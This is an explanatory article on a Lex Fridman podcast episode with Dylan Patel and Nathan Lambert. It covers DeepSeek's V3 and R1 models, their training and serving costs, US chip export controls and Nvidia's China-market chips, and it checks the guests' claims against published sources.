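# Dylan Patel and Nathan Lambert on DeepSeek, China and chip export controls (Lex Fridman Podcast #459)

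## The episode, DeepSeek's models and the chip rules of early 2025

DeepSeek is a Chinese company that builds large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. In December 2024 and January 2025 it released two models, V3 and R1, that came close to the best American ones and that anyone could download. DeepSeek put the cost of V3's training run at about $5.6 million, a small sum for the field. Investors began to doubt that AI would need as many expensive chips as they had assumed. On 27 January 2025 they sold shares in Nvidia, the American company whose graphics processors (GPUs) do most of the world's AI computing, and its market value fell by about $600 billion.

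A week later, on 3 February, the podcaster Lex Fridman published *DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA, xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*, a conversation of more than five hours with Dylan Patel, who analyses the chip industry, and Nathan Lambert, who trains language models. They discussed how DeepSeek had worked so cheaply, which Nvidia chips China could still get, and whether US restrictions on those chips help or hurt the United States. OpenAI released o3-mini, a small reasoning model and R1's obvious rival, right after they finished recording, so the guests could only say what they expected of it. Fridman added in his introduction that the two models had similar benchmark scores, but that R1 was cheaper and was the only one to show its full reasoning. He still felt that o3-mini was the better model on its "high" setting.

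Patel founded and runs SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and data centres. His first-hand knowledge is of hardware, specifically who buys which chips, how many, and for what. Clients pay him for figures that the buyers do not publish. This makes him worth hearing on DeepSeek, but it also means that readers have only his word for some of his numbers.

Lambert, who praises DeepSeek's openness, works at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit that campaigns for openness and releases its models together with the data and code behind them. He describes training failures from experience. At 00:43:56 in the podcast's transcript, he recalled that one of Ai2's earlier training runs failed because of text from a Reddit forum whose members post long strings of the letter M to imitate a microwave oven. He also said that he had never done the very low-level chip programming for which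 he admires DeepSeek's engineers.

Fridman calls himself a fan of both guests, and nobody should expect a cross-examination. He knows the models as a programmer who uses them. Two of the episode's five sponsors, Invideo AI and GitHub, sell AI products. For DeepSeek's training methods the guests relied mainly on the company's papers, and Lambert conceded at 00:37:54 that outsiders have to take it on trust that DeepSeek shares its most important details. (A listener who wants to find a passage in the audio should add about ten minutes to the transcript's timestamps.)

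### One base model, two products

A language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a common word or a piece of a longer one. Developers build the model in stages. In pre-training, the first and by far the largest stage, the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text, most of it from the web. The result is a base model, which can continue a passage but makes a poor assistant. Post-training makes it a useful one. Developers train it on examples of good answers (instruction tuning), then adjust it towards the answers that human raters prefer (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

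DeepSeek's product names confused many people, and Lambert explained them starting at 00:12:11. The company pre-trained one large model, called V3 Base, and then post-trained it in two ways. The standard method produced V3, a chat model released around 26 December 2024. A newer method, aimed at step-by-step reasoning, produced R1, released on 20 January 2025.

Nearly all of V3's training compute went into the base model that the two products share. According to DeepSeek's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the base has 671 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. It uses a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so only 37 billion parameters are used to process any one token. DeepSeek pre-trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens in less than two months, using a cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Pre-training took 2.664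 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), while V3's post-training took 5,000, less than 0.2 per cent of the total.

In V3's post-training, DeepSeek's engineers used a model from the R1 series as a teacher, passing some of its habits of checking and reflection on to V3, a technique known as distillation. V3 got part of its skill at reasoning this way, so the two models were not the fully separate branches Lambert described. Some version of R1 must also have existed before V3's release. Lambert said that outsiders did not know exactly when DeepSeek had trained R1, and guessed that it was around the time of V3's release or soon after.

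V3 starts answering at once, while R1 first shows the user a long chain of reasoning, often pages of it, which a hidden marker separates from the answer. Fridman read out an example in which R1 had worked for 157 seconds on a request for one truly novel insight about humans. OpenAI's reasoning models showed users only a summary of their reasoning, and Lambert thought that seeing it in full helped make R1 popular outside the AI world.

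Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and run them. R1 carries the MIT licence, which allows commercial use and lets people train other models on its outputs. Ai2's stricter standard for "open source" also requires the training data and code, which DeepSeek did not release. Lambert explained at 00:10:55 that weights are very large matrices of numbers that a person can run on a computer with no internet connection. The worry about Chinese access to American data therefore applies to DeepSeek's app, or to any other company that hosts the model, and not to the downloaded file.

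R1's training is the newer part. DeepSeek's researchers gave V3 Base questions with answers that a computer can check, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with tests. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that they began with no human examples of reasoning. The model writes a batch of attempts at each question, and simple rules score each attempt for a correct final answer and for showing the working before the answer. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization, then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. It bases each adjustment on the attempt's score minus the batch's average, divided by the batch's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of 16 attempts are right and earn one point each, while the rest earn none. The average is 0.25, so the adjustment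 is about +1.7 for a right attempt and −0.6 for a wrong one. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

This first model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. Its chains of reasoning grew longer during training, although nobody had asked for length, but they were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. So the team started again from V3 Base with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and repeated the reinforcement learning, adding a reward for keeping to one language. Next they had the model generate many answers, kept the good ones, mixed in non-reasoning material and fine-tuned on the combined set. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) puts that set at about 800,000 samples. A last round of reinforcement learning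 added rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

Guo and colleagues give scores for each stage of training. On the mathematics examination, the readable examples at first lowered the model's score by almost 19 points, but the finished R1 scored 79.8 per cent, hardly above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges answers to everyday requests, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6. R1's reasoning came from training on the checkable questions, and most of the remaining work went into making it pleasant to use. Lambert added at 00:18:02 that American laboratories had used the technique for several years without publishing every detail.

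### High-Flyer and its 10,000 chips

DeepSeek had funding and computing hardware before it had a famous model. It belongs to High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm, and Liang Wenfeng is chief executive of both. Patel explained (from 00:51:30) that such funds adopted GPUs early, partly because software that reads a press release faster than its rivals can trade on it first. In 2021 High-Flyer announced a cluster of 10,000 A100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. Patel called it a "verifiable fact" that this was the largest cluster in China, then immediately said only that the company claimed it was. The weaker statement is better supported, since he cited only the company's own announcements.

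Lambert pointed out that the purchase came before any US controls on such chips. Export rules govern sales and transfers, and do not require buyers to give up chips they already have. The next public figure after 2021 is the 2,048 H800s used to train V3. Patel's firm believed DeepSeek and the fund together had closer to 50,000 GPUs, which they used for trading and research as well as training.

The episode covered Liang's motives only through Lambert, who had read translated interviews. Lambert said Liang wants China to lead a software ecosystem of its own and has said that DeepSeek will not switch to closed models.

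### The export rules up to the recording

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the department's chip controls. The first set, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. An exporter needed a licence to send a chip to China only if the chip reached both a computing speed limit and an interconnect limit, and officials would presume against granting one. The computing speed limit was 4,800, measured in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip reaches that limit with 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The limit for interconnect, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips, was 600 gigabytes per second.

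By Nvidia's published specifications, the A100 barely met both thresholds, at 4,992 and 600. The newer H100 exceeded them easily. Nvidia responded with two chips for the Chinese market, the A800 and the H800, each with its interconnect cut to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was legal even though it kept the H100's computing speed, which was more than three times the limit.

A year later the bureau closed that gap. In its press release, *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), it announced that it would drop the interconnect test and add a "performance density threshold" to prevent further workarounds. Performance density is a chip's computing score divided by its area in square millimetres. Without this test, Nvidia could have offered small chips that each scored under 4,800, and a buyer could have wired more of them together. Under the bureau's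 *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a data-centre chip needs a licence if it scores at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. Exporters had to notify the government before shipping a band of weaker chips to China. The bureau also extended the licence requirement to sales anywhere in the world to buyers headquartered in China.

| Rule | Test | Nvidia chips it stopped for China | Nvidia chips it left open |
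|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Computing score of 4,800 and interconnect of 600 GB/s, both together | A100, H100 | A800, H800 |
| October 2023 | Computing score of 4,800, or 1,600 with high density; no interconnect test | A100, A800, H100, H800, L40, L40S, RTX 4090 | H20, which Nvidia designed afterwards |
| January 2025 (AI diffusion rule) | Licences for advanced chips worldwide, with caps for most countries | The same as before | H20 |

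At 00:59:09, Patel spent about a minute and a half describing the rules from memory. The first part of his account matches the official text: he described a "two-factor scale" of interconnect and computing speed, and an H800 with full speed and reduced interconnect. He then said the government had reduced the test to "just floating point operations". He was right that the test no longer included interconnect, but he left out density, which matters for the H20, the chip he discussed next. By Nvidia's specifications, the H20 scores 2,368, with a density of about 2.9. The notification band began at a score of 2,400, or at 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Nvidia had kept the chip below both thresholds, and because the rules no longer limited interconnect, it could leave that at the H100's level.

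Patel was less precise about dates. He placed the H800 ban in 2023 and its implementation in 2024, but the rule was due to take effect on 17 November 2023. Nvidia listed the H800 among the affected products in a filing of 17 October (Nvidia, 2023), and on 23 October the government told the company that the curbs applied immediately, as Fox Business reported in *Nvidia says US sped up export curbs on AI chips*. The error matters because Patel also dated DeepSeek's purchase of its 2,048 H800s to "late 2023" and counted them among the legally shipped chips. Both can be true only if Nvidia shipped them before the last week of October, and he gave no delivery date.

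Patel's summary stopped at the H20, although the government had issued a much broader rule, the AI diffusion rule, on 13 January 2025, about three weeks before the episode came out. The rule exempted 18 allies, set caps for about 120 countries, and barred adversaries, including China and Russia, from getting advanced chips, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. It also introduced the first controls on model weights, but only for the most advanced closed models, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. It did not cover weights that had already been published, such as DeepSeek's.

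The new rule changed little for China itself, because powerful chips already needed licences that officials meant to refuse. It mainly targeted third countries through which chips or computing power might reach Chinese firms. Exporters did not have to comply until 15 May 2025, according to Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025), and the Commerce Department dropped the rule that month, before that date. When Fridman, Patel and Lambert spoke, Nvidia could still sell the H20 in China without a licence to any buyer that Washington had not blacklisted.

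## What DeepSeek's models cost to train, and why R1 was sold so cheaply

The $5.576 million figure that alarmed investors is an estimate of the rent for the chips that trained V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates it by multiplying the hours DeepSeek's H800 chips worked on the model by an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour. The total of 2.788 million GPU-hours includes 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle long documents, and 5,000 for post-training. This is about 57 days of work on 2,048 chips.

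The $2 rent is plausible. Patel used roughly the same price for H100s at 02:08:13, and *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists on-demand prices of $2.49 to $2.69 at the cloud company RunPod in April 2026. At RunPod's prices, the same hours would cost $7 million to $7.5 million.

### What held the cost down

At 00:25:16 Patel credited most of DeepSeek's efficiency to mixture of experts and multi-head latent attention (MLA), which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text. Mixture of experts matters more for the cost of training.

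V3 is a stack of layers. Each has an attention part, which relates tokens to one another, and a feed-forward network, which normally holds most of the parameters. In 58 of the layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward network with 256 small networks, called "routed experts", plus one shared expert that processes every token. A router scores the 256 for each token and sends the token to the best eight. The layer then adds up their outputs in proportion to the scores. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calculated that the routed experts hold 653 billion of V3's 671 billion parameters, so nearly all of the model is idle for any given token. Mixtral, an earlier open model from the French company Mistral, used two of its eight experts for each token.

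Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. For V3 that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as many operations, but the model would probably have been better, so the fair comparison is between models of equal quality. On that basis, Lambert put the saving at about 30 per cent, with wide variation.

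Sparse models are hard to train. If the router keeps choosing the same few experts, the GPUs that hold them fall behind while the others wait. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, called an auxiliary loss, to the training objective, but this competes with the main objective of predicting the next token. DeepSeek's engineers instead gave each expert an adjustable bias. The router adds this bias to the expert's score when picking the top eight, but not when weighting their outputs. After every training step, the software slightly lowers the bias of overloaded experts and raises that of underused ones. V3 still uses a very small auxiliary loss to discourage extreme imbalance within a single text. Lambert said that outsiders could not tell how much the change helped.

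DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles the speed of the main calculations. But 8 bits cover a narrow range, so one unusually large value can wipe out the detail in all the values scaled with it. The engineers scaled the numbers in small groups to confine the damage to one group. They also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when it summed products, enough to cause errors of almost 2 per cent in one test. To reduce these errors, they moved the partial sums to more precise parts of the chip at short intervals. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss stayed within 0.25 per cent of the 16-bit result. DeepSeek presented its work as the first proof that 8-bit training works on an extremely large model. In *DeepSeek Debates*, a SemiAnalysis article published three days before the episode,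 Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) answered that leading American laboratories had trained in 8 bits for some time.

The low-level programming that Lambert admired handled communication between GPUs. V3's experts sit on different GPUs, so each token's data has to travel to eight experts and back in each of 58 layers. Epoch AI estimated that just the outward trips in one direction of the training calculation would have taken more than 11 days over InfiniBand, the network that connects the servers. With the return trips and the other direction included, communication could have taken longer than the whole training run.

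NVLink connects the eight GPUs inside each server at about three times InfiniBand's speed. DeepSeek's engineers sent each token to at most four servers, and used NVLink to pass it on to the right GPU. They had the chips compute on one batch of data while exchanging another. They also reserved 20 of each GPU's hundred-odd cores for moving data, and wrote some of the code in PTX, a language close to the chip's own instructions. Most developers leave all this to Nvidia's standard communication library, which works with any model but is somewhat slower.

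At 00:32:18, Patel said this was done out of necessity, because the export rules had left DeepSeek with chips whose interconnect was slow. The rules explain only part of the problem, since Nvidia complied with them by slowing NVLink, while the worst bottleneck was InfiniBand, which H100 clusters also use. An American laboratory training such a sparse model would have faced much of the same problem.

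Some people suspected that DeepSeek had understated its costs. Epoch AI tested this by calculating how much of the chips' theoretical maximum performance the training must have used, and got about 23 per cent. That figure is unremarkable, and Epoch AI found the reported cost, if anything, high for a model with this design. Meta's Llama 3 70B took about twice as much computation to train and scored well below V3, which Epoch AI attributed to DeepSeek's better design and perhaps better data.

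The larger Llama 3 405B used 30.8 million GPU-hours, nearly 12 times as many as V3's pre-training. It uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times the 37 billion that V3 uses, so sparsity alone could account for most of the difference. V3 was very efficient compared with Meta's open models. The closed American laboratories do not publish comparable figures, but Epoch AI's best guess was that DeepSeek trailed them in software efficiency by about six months.

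### What the figure leaves out

DeepSeek's $5.576 million figure for V3 is the price of renting GPUs for one training run. The V3 report states that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also leaves out salaries and any earlier failed runs.

At 00:56:33, Lambert gave a rule of thumb that the experiments for a notable new model use two to four times as much computation as the final run. He gave the same range in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, an article for his newsletter, Interconnects. By this rule, V3's experiments and final run together would have cost three to five times the published figure, or roughly $17 million to $28 million. The rule describes common practice at other laboratories, and nobody outside DeepSeek knows whether it applies there. Lambert's team fine-tuned about 1,000 models before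 settling on a post-training recipe for Tülu 3, one of Ai2's models.

The V3 report's cost table lists 5,000 GPU-hours, or $10,000, for post-training, so Patel was wrong when he said at 00:57:02 that DeepSeek had discussed only the pre-training of the base model and not the cost of post-training the chat model. The mistake matters little, since pre-training makes up 96 per cent of the total. The post-training figure also leaves out the cost of training the R1-series model that served as V3's teacher. Patel was right that DeepSeek had published nothing on the cost of R1 or of the company's research.

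Patel's own firm's estimates are far larger. He and his colleagues believed that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Patel said on the podcast that some of the H100s were smuggled. The firm estimated the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million.

The public evidence for this is thin. The free part of the article cites no purchase records or named sources, and refers readers to a model of the chip market that SemiAnalysis sells. Lambert's article mentioned estimates from 20,000 to 50,000, the highest from Patel, but these were in A100 equivalents. An A100 has roughly a third of an H100's computing speed, so the two figures of 50,000 represent very different amounts of computing power. Lambert guessed that DeepSeek's total costs were closer to $500 million a year,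 but added that he knew little about the cost of doing business in China.

SemiAnalysis's $1.6 billion estimate and the $5.6 million figure could both be right, because they cover different things. A team that already knew how to train V3 would pay $5.6 million to rent the chips for the final run. The $1.6 billion is the cost, over several years, of owning enough hardware to develop training methods, serve customers and run a hedge fund. V3's final run would have used well under 1 per cent of what 50,000 such chips can do in a year. Patel said Meta had similarly bought more than 400,000 GPUs and trained Llama 3 on 16,000 of them.

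Much of the panic came from comparing DeepSeek's bill for one training run with the billions that OpenAI spends on everything, including research and salaries. Patel and colleagues estimated that training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model from the American company Anthropic, cost tens of millions of dollars. On a like-for-like comparison, V3 was several times cheaper to train, perhaps ten times, but not a thousand times.

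### R1's training bill

The R1 paper did not give computing costs when it came out in January 2025. Patel and colleagues thought DeepSeek left them out deliberately, because the true figure would show that it had more GPUs than it admitted. Epoch AI estimated the cost at about $1 million from the paper's description of the training, but the estimate relied heavily on guesses about the number of attempts in each batch.

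DeepSeek supplied the figure in September 2025, when *Nature* published the paper. According to the expanded preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), training used 512 H800s for about 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 hours for R1.

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3 pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3 long-document training | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3 post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
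| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Generating R1's fine-tuning examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three lines come to $294,000. Many headlines gave this as the cost of R1, but Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* pointed out that it comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model. The $294,000 also excludes preparatory experiments, which DeepSeek ran on A100s with a smaller, 30-billion-parameter model.

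If the figure is accurate, a quarter of the known H800 cluster was enough to train R1 in under two weeks. DeepSeek would have needed no hidden chips, and Patel and colleagues read too much into its silence. Nobody outside DeepSeek has audited the hours, but they are consistent with Epoch AI's independent estimate, though on the low side of it.

### The 27-fold price gap

OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, its reasoning model at the time. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1, about one twenty-seventh as much. Patel attributed part of the gap to OpenAI's gross margin on inference, which he said was above 75 per cent (from 02:12:40). At exactly 75 per cent, a million output tokens would cost OpenAI $15 to produce, still about seven times R1's price.

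To explain the remainder, he compared DeepSeek with American companies such as Together AI and Fireworks, which were running its model for their own customers. They charged five to seven times as much as DeepSeek and, he said, made only modest profits. He concluded that DeepSeek was simply very good at running the model, and named MLA and its mixture of experts among the reasons. Those features don't quite explain the difference, because the other companies were running the same model with the same architecture. Lambert suggested a more plausible explanation, that DeepSeek probably had unreleased low-level software for serving the model efficiently.

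The other possibility was that DeepSeek sold R1 at cost or below. Patel called its profit on the API (the paid service for developers) "unknown" but doubted there was any, and said Liang could cover losses with money from the hedge fund. He did not think the Chinese government was subsidising it. In a SemiAnalysis article, he and his colleagues judged that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win market share, and Epoch AI also thought its margin was very small. But a low price did not prove a subsidy. Patel and his colleagues noted that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking was cheaper than R1, and that Google was unlikely to be selling it at cost.

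On 1 March 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of serving V3 and R1. The Edge Malaysia's *China's DeepSeek says theoretical profit margin is 545% for its AI models* (2025) reported a theoretical profit margin of 545 per cent. The models processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, according to The Decoder, and 56.3 per cent of the input came from a cache of text they had already processed. Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* lists $87,072 in chip rent, again at $2 an hour, and $562,027 in revenue if every token had been sold at R1's prices.

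Cached input at $0.14 per million tokens brings in about $48,000, other input at $0.55 about $146,000, and output at $2.19 about $368,000, for a total of about $562,000. The 545 per cent figure is profit divided by cost. The gross margin, which is the measure Patel used for OpenAI, is about 85 per cent.

DeepSeek called this margin theoretical. Its real revenue was lower because it charged less for V3 than for R1, offered its website and app for free, and gave customers a discount at night. DeepSeek needed only about 15 per cent of the theoretical revenue to cover the chip rent, but the figures do not show whether it collected that much, and it also had to pay for research and salaries. So Patel may have been right that DeepSeek made no money overall, but he was probably wrong about R1's price, which seems to have been several times what the chips cost to run.

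That undermines his account of the gap with o1. If both companies had high margins, OpenAI's mark-up cannot explain much of the difference. If all of DeepSeek's rent for the day is assigned to output tokens and none to input, a million output tokens cost 52 cents. Patel's numbers imply up to $15 for o1. Either o1 was far more expensive to run, or OpenAI's margin on it was well above 75 per cent. OpenAI has not published enough about o1 to show which is true. DeepSeek's figures also slightly understate the cost of serving users, because they exclude the hours its machines spent on research at night, when demand fell.

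### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI's terms of service forbid for competing products. If R1 learned its skills from o1, OpenAI paid part of the real cost of developing them.

Lambert said at 03:26:04 that distillation is standard practice: companies distil from their own larger models, and researchers, including his team, distil from OpenAI's. He knew of start-ups that had openly built their first models this way and kept their accounts. He also doubted that it was illegal, because terms of service bind the account holder and the usual penalty is losing the account. Someone who finds ChatGPT's answers on the web and trains on them hasn't agreed to those terms. Patel asked why training on a model's outputs should be less ethical than training on other people's writing from the internet, as OpenAI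 had done.

None of this settles whether DeepSeek did it. The often-cited fact that a model sometimes claims to be ChatGPT is weak evidence. Patel explained that so much ChatGPT text is now online that models pick up the claim without deliberate copying. Because o1 hid its full reasoning, an ordinary customer could not have collected its reasoning chains to train R1 on. Lambert thought it very unlikely that DeepSeek had obtained them by hacking.

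During *Nature*'s peer review, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, Scientific American reported, though they said its base model, V3, had inevitably absorbed AI-written text from the web. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, could not be completely sure, but noted that other laboratories had tried DeepSeek's recipe and got strong results without such examples. Those results are good evidence that R1 did not need reasoning examples from OpenAI's o1. They are weaker evidence about V3, whose training data DeepSeek has not released, and the reported denial covers only reasoning examples.

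### Cheaper models and the demand for chips

Investors sold Nvidia because they expected efficient models to need fewer chips. Patel replied at 03:17:11 with the Jevons paradox, the idea that people may use more of a resource in total when they can use it more efficiently. It is named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed it in the use of coal. But a model that needs a fifth of the chip time per answer raises total demand for chips only if people ask for more than five times as many answers.

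Patel's evidence was recent and anecdotal. He said that Amazon's prices for H100s had risen since V3's release and that H200s, which have more memory, were almost out of stock. Lambert had struggled that week to find even 16 or 32 H100s for a demonstration. On the podcast Patel called the paradox "true", but his article with colleagues had called it overhyped, though closer to reality than the idea of a chip glut. The article also cited an argument by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that better models are worth so much that labs immediately spend any savings on larger ones.

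In the podcast, Patel expected Nvidia's revenue to grow from "a hundred something billion" dollars in 2024 to more than $200 billion in 2025. Revenue did keep growing after early 2025, with most of the growth coming from data centres, so investors who expected DeepSeek's efficiency to shrink the market were wrong.

The paradox is harder to prove, because nobody knows how many chips companies would have bought if models had stayed expensive. Sales also rose for other reasons: reasoning models write far more tokens per answer, and companies build data centres for demand they only expect. Rents are a more direct sign of demand. In April 2026 RunPod charged $2.49 an hour for a chip Nvidia had introduced in 2022, more than the $2 or so Patel had quoted 15 months earlier. Older chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. The two prices may reflect different contract terms, but they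 don't suggest a glut.

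## Why reasoning models need memory, and which chips China could get

Patel argued on the Lex Fridman Podcast (from 01:54:44) that the long answers of reasoning models had changed which chips are worth having. He compared chips on computing speed in FLOPS (floating-point operations per second), memory, and interconnect with other chips. Memory here means both how much data a chip can hold and how fast it can read that data (memory bandwidth). The export rules at the time limited computing speed, but both guests thought reasoning depended more on memory.

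### Why output costs more than input

Attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to one another, uses three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. The layer compares the new token's query with each earlier token's key, and the closer the match, the more of the earlier token's value it mixes in. Keys and values stay the same as the text grows, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recalculating them.

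Developers pay more for output tokens than for input tokens, although the amount of arithmetic per token is about the same. Lambert said he didn't know why, and Patel explained it at 02:03:46. When a user pastes in a long document, the model can process all the tokens in parallel, so the chip reads the model's weights (its parameters) from memory once and applies them to thousands of tokens. The model generates output tokens one at a time, because each depends on the last, and for every one the chip has to read the weights again, plus the whole KV cache so far.

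In tests reported in *HBM Is Not All You Need* (2026), an A100 processing prompts of about 4,000 tokens left 97 per cent of its memory bandwidth idle. By contrast, when a model writes, memory is the bottleneck and most of the chip's computing speed goes unused.

Operators reduce the waste by serving many users at once, so that reading the weights once produces a token for each user. But every user has a separate KV cache, which takes up memory.

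### Four hundred and fifty users or forty-five

The guests discussed a chart for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open model at the time, running on eight H100s. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng et al., 2025), a paper from DeepSeek, reports that this model's cache takes 516 KB per token. Eight H100s have 640 GB of memory, and the weights, stored at 8 bits each, fill 405 GB. The remaining 235 GB can hold the cache for about 455,000 tokens, enough for roughly 450 users with 1,000 tokens each but only 45 with 10,000 each. With 64 users, the number in the chart, memory runs out at about 7,100 tokens each. Lambert said that reasoning models write tens of thousands.

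Patel put the rent for such a server at $16 an hour. An H100 needs at least 24 milliseconds to read its full memory once, so each user gets at most 42 tokens per second. The server can therefore generate up to 19,000 tokens per second for the 450 users but only 1,900 for the 45, which raises the rent per million tokens from 23 cents to $2.33. Real servers are slower. This increase is why Lambert said that long reasoning multiplies the cost of serving a model.

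The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, as the example shows. Both guests called memory use "quadratic", which would mean that text ten times as long needs a hundred times the memory. The total work of attention does grow quadratically. The thousandth token is compared with 999 earlier ones and the ten-thousandth with 9,999, so an answer ten times as long takes about a hundred times as many comparisons. Older software also needed quadratic memory to process a prompt, because it wrote out the full table of comparisons, but FlashAttention, a technique Patel mentioned in passing, avoids this. The guests were still right that long answers crowd out other users.

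### How DeepSeek shrank the cache

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) replaces the separate keys and values with one short list of numbers per layer, from which the model can recover what it needs. The model learns this compression during training. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) reports that the list has 576 numbers in DeepSeek-V2, V3's predecessor. With a list of the same length, two bytes per number and 61 layers, V3 would need a cache of about 70 KB per token, which matches Zhao and colleagues' figure.

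Lambert said at 02:11:33 that MLA saves 80 to 90 per cent of attention's memory, and Patel replied that the comparison was with the original form of attention, not with what other developers were using. Published figures show a large saving even over models that use grouped-query attention, which shrinks the cache by sharing keys and values. V3's cache is 86 per cent smaller than that of one such model, Llama 3.1 405B, and 79 per cent smaller than that of another, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. Part of the saving comes from V3 having fewer layers, but MLA still stores 72 per cent less per layer than either model.

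V3 still needs a lot of memory despite its small cache. Its 671 billion weights take up 671 GB at 8 bits each, more than eight H100s can hold. Eight H200s can hold them, since each has 141 GB according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). This is consistent with Patel's remark that R1 had created a rush for H200s.

MLA also helps only with the right software. A common way to divide a model among chips is to give each one some of the attention heads, the parallel units that do the comparing. But all the heads share MLA's compressed list, so every chip must keep a full copy of the cache. Liu (2026) calculated in *Think Before You Grid-Search* that 16 H20s divided in this way could serve a later version of V3 to about 70 users with 8,000 tokens each. Giving each chip its own users instead, and spreading the experts across the chips, raised the limit to about 644. Although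 these figures were calculated rather than measured, they suggest one reason companies running the same DeepSeek model could have very different costs.

### What Nvidia took out of the H20

The H800 and the H20 are each weaker than the H100 in a different way.

| | H100 | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit computing speed (trillion operations per second) | 989 | 989 | 148 |
| 8-bit computing speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,979 | 1,979 | 296 |
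| Memory (GB) | 80 | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 3.35 | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| NVLink interconnect (GB per second) | 900 | 400 | 900 |
| 8-bit operations possible per byte read | 590 | 590 | 74 |

Nvidia's product page lists twice these computing speeds for the H100 because Nvidia assumes that half of the numbers in certain calculations are zero and that the chip can skip them. The H20 figures are second-hand, from TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* and from Liu. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a would-be buyer was told only to contact the sales team.

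Patel said at 01:56:28 that the H20 had a third of the H100's FLOPS on paper, and closer to half or even 60 per cent in practice. The H20's published FLOPS are 15 per cent of the H100's. He may have compared the H20's 8-bit speed with the H100's 16-bit speed, which gives 30 per cent.

His point about practice is partly right, since a slower chip spends less of its time waiting for data. V3's training used about 23 per cent of the H800s' maximum speed. An H20 would have to sustain 77 per cent of its own maximum to train at half the H800s' pace, and 92 per cent to train at 60 per cent of it. Liu reports that H20s reach 89 per cent on isolated calculations, but a whole training run is never that efficient, so half the pace is optimistic and 60 per cent is out of reach.

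The H20's slower computing matters much less for writing output. Liu estimates that a DeepSeek-type model serving 64 users needs about 11 operations for every byte it reads. The H20 can do 74 and the H100 can do 590, so both spend most of their time waiting for memory. The H20's memory is larger and faster than the H100's. When *SPAD* (2025) halved the number of cores in a simulated H100, writing slowed by only 22 per cent.

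Eight H20s running Llama 3.1 405B would have room for about 70 users with 10,000 tokens each, against 45 on eight H100s, and would need roughly as long for the arithmetic as for reading memory. The cheaper, weaker chip can therefore do better when answers are long, so Patel was right that the H20 is better for "certain tasks". With 1,000 tokens each, the H20s would have room for 700 users, but the arithmetic for that many would take about a quarter of a second per token, and the H100s would generate more than six times as much text in total.

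It is still a poor chip for processing long prompts, but an operator can give that job to other chips. DeepSeek already processes prompts and generates output on separate groups of chips. According to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), it used groups of 32 H800s for input and groups of 144 for output.

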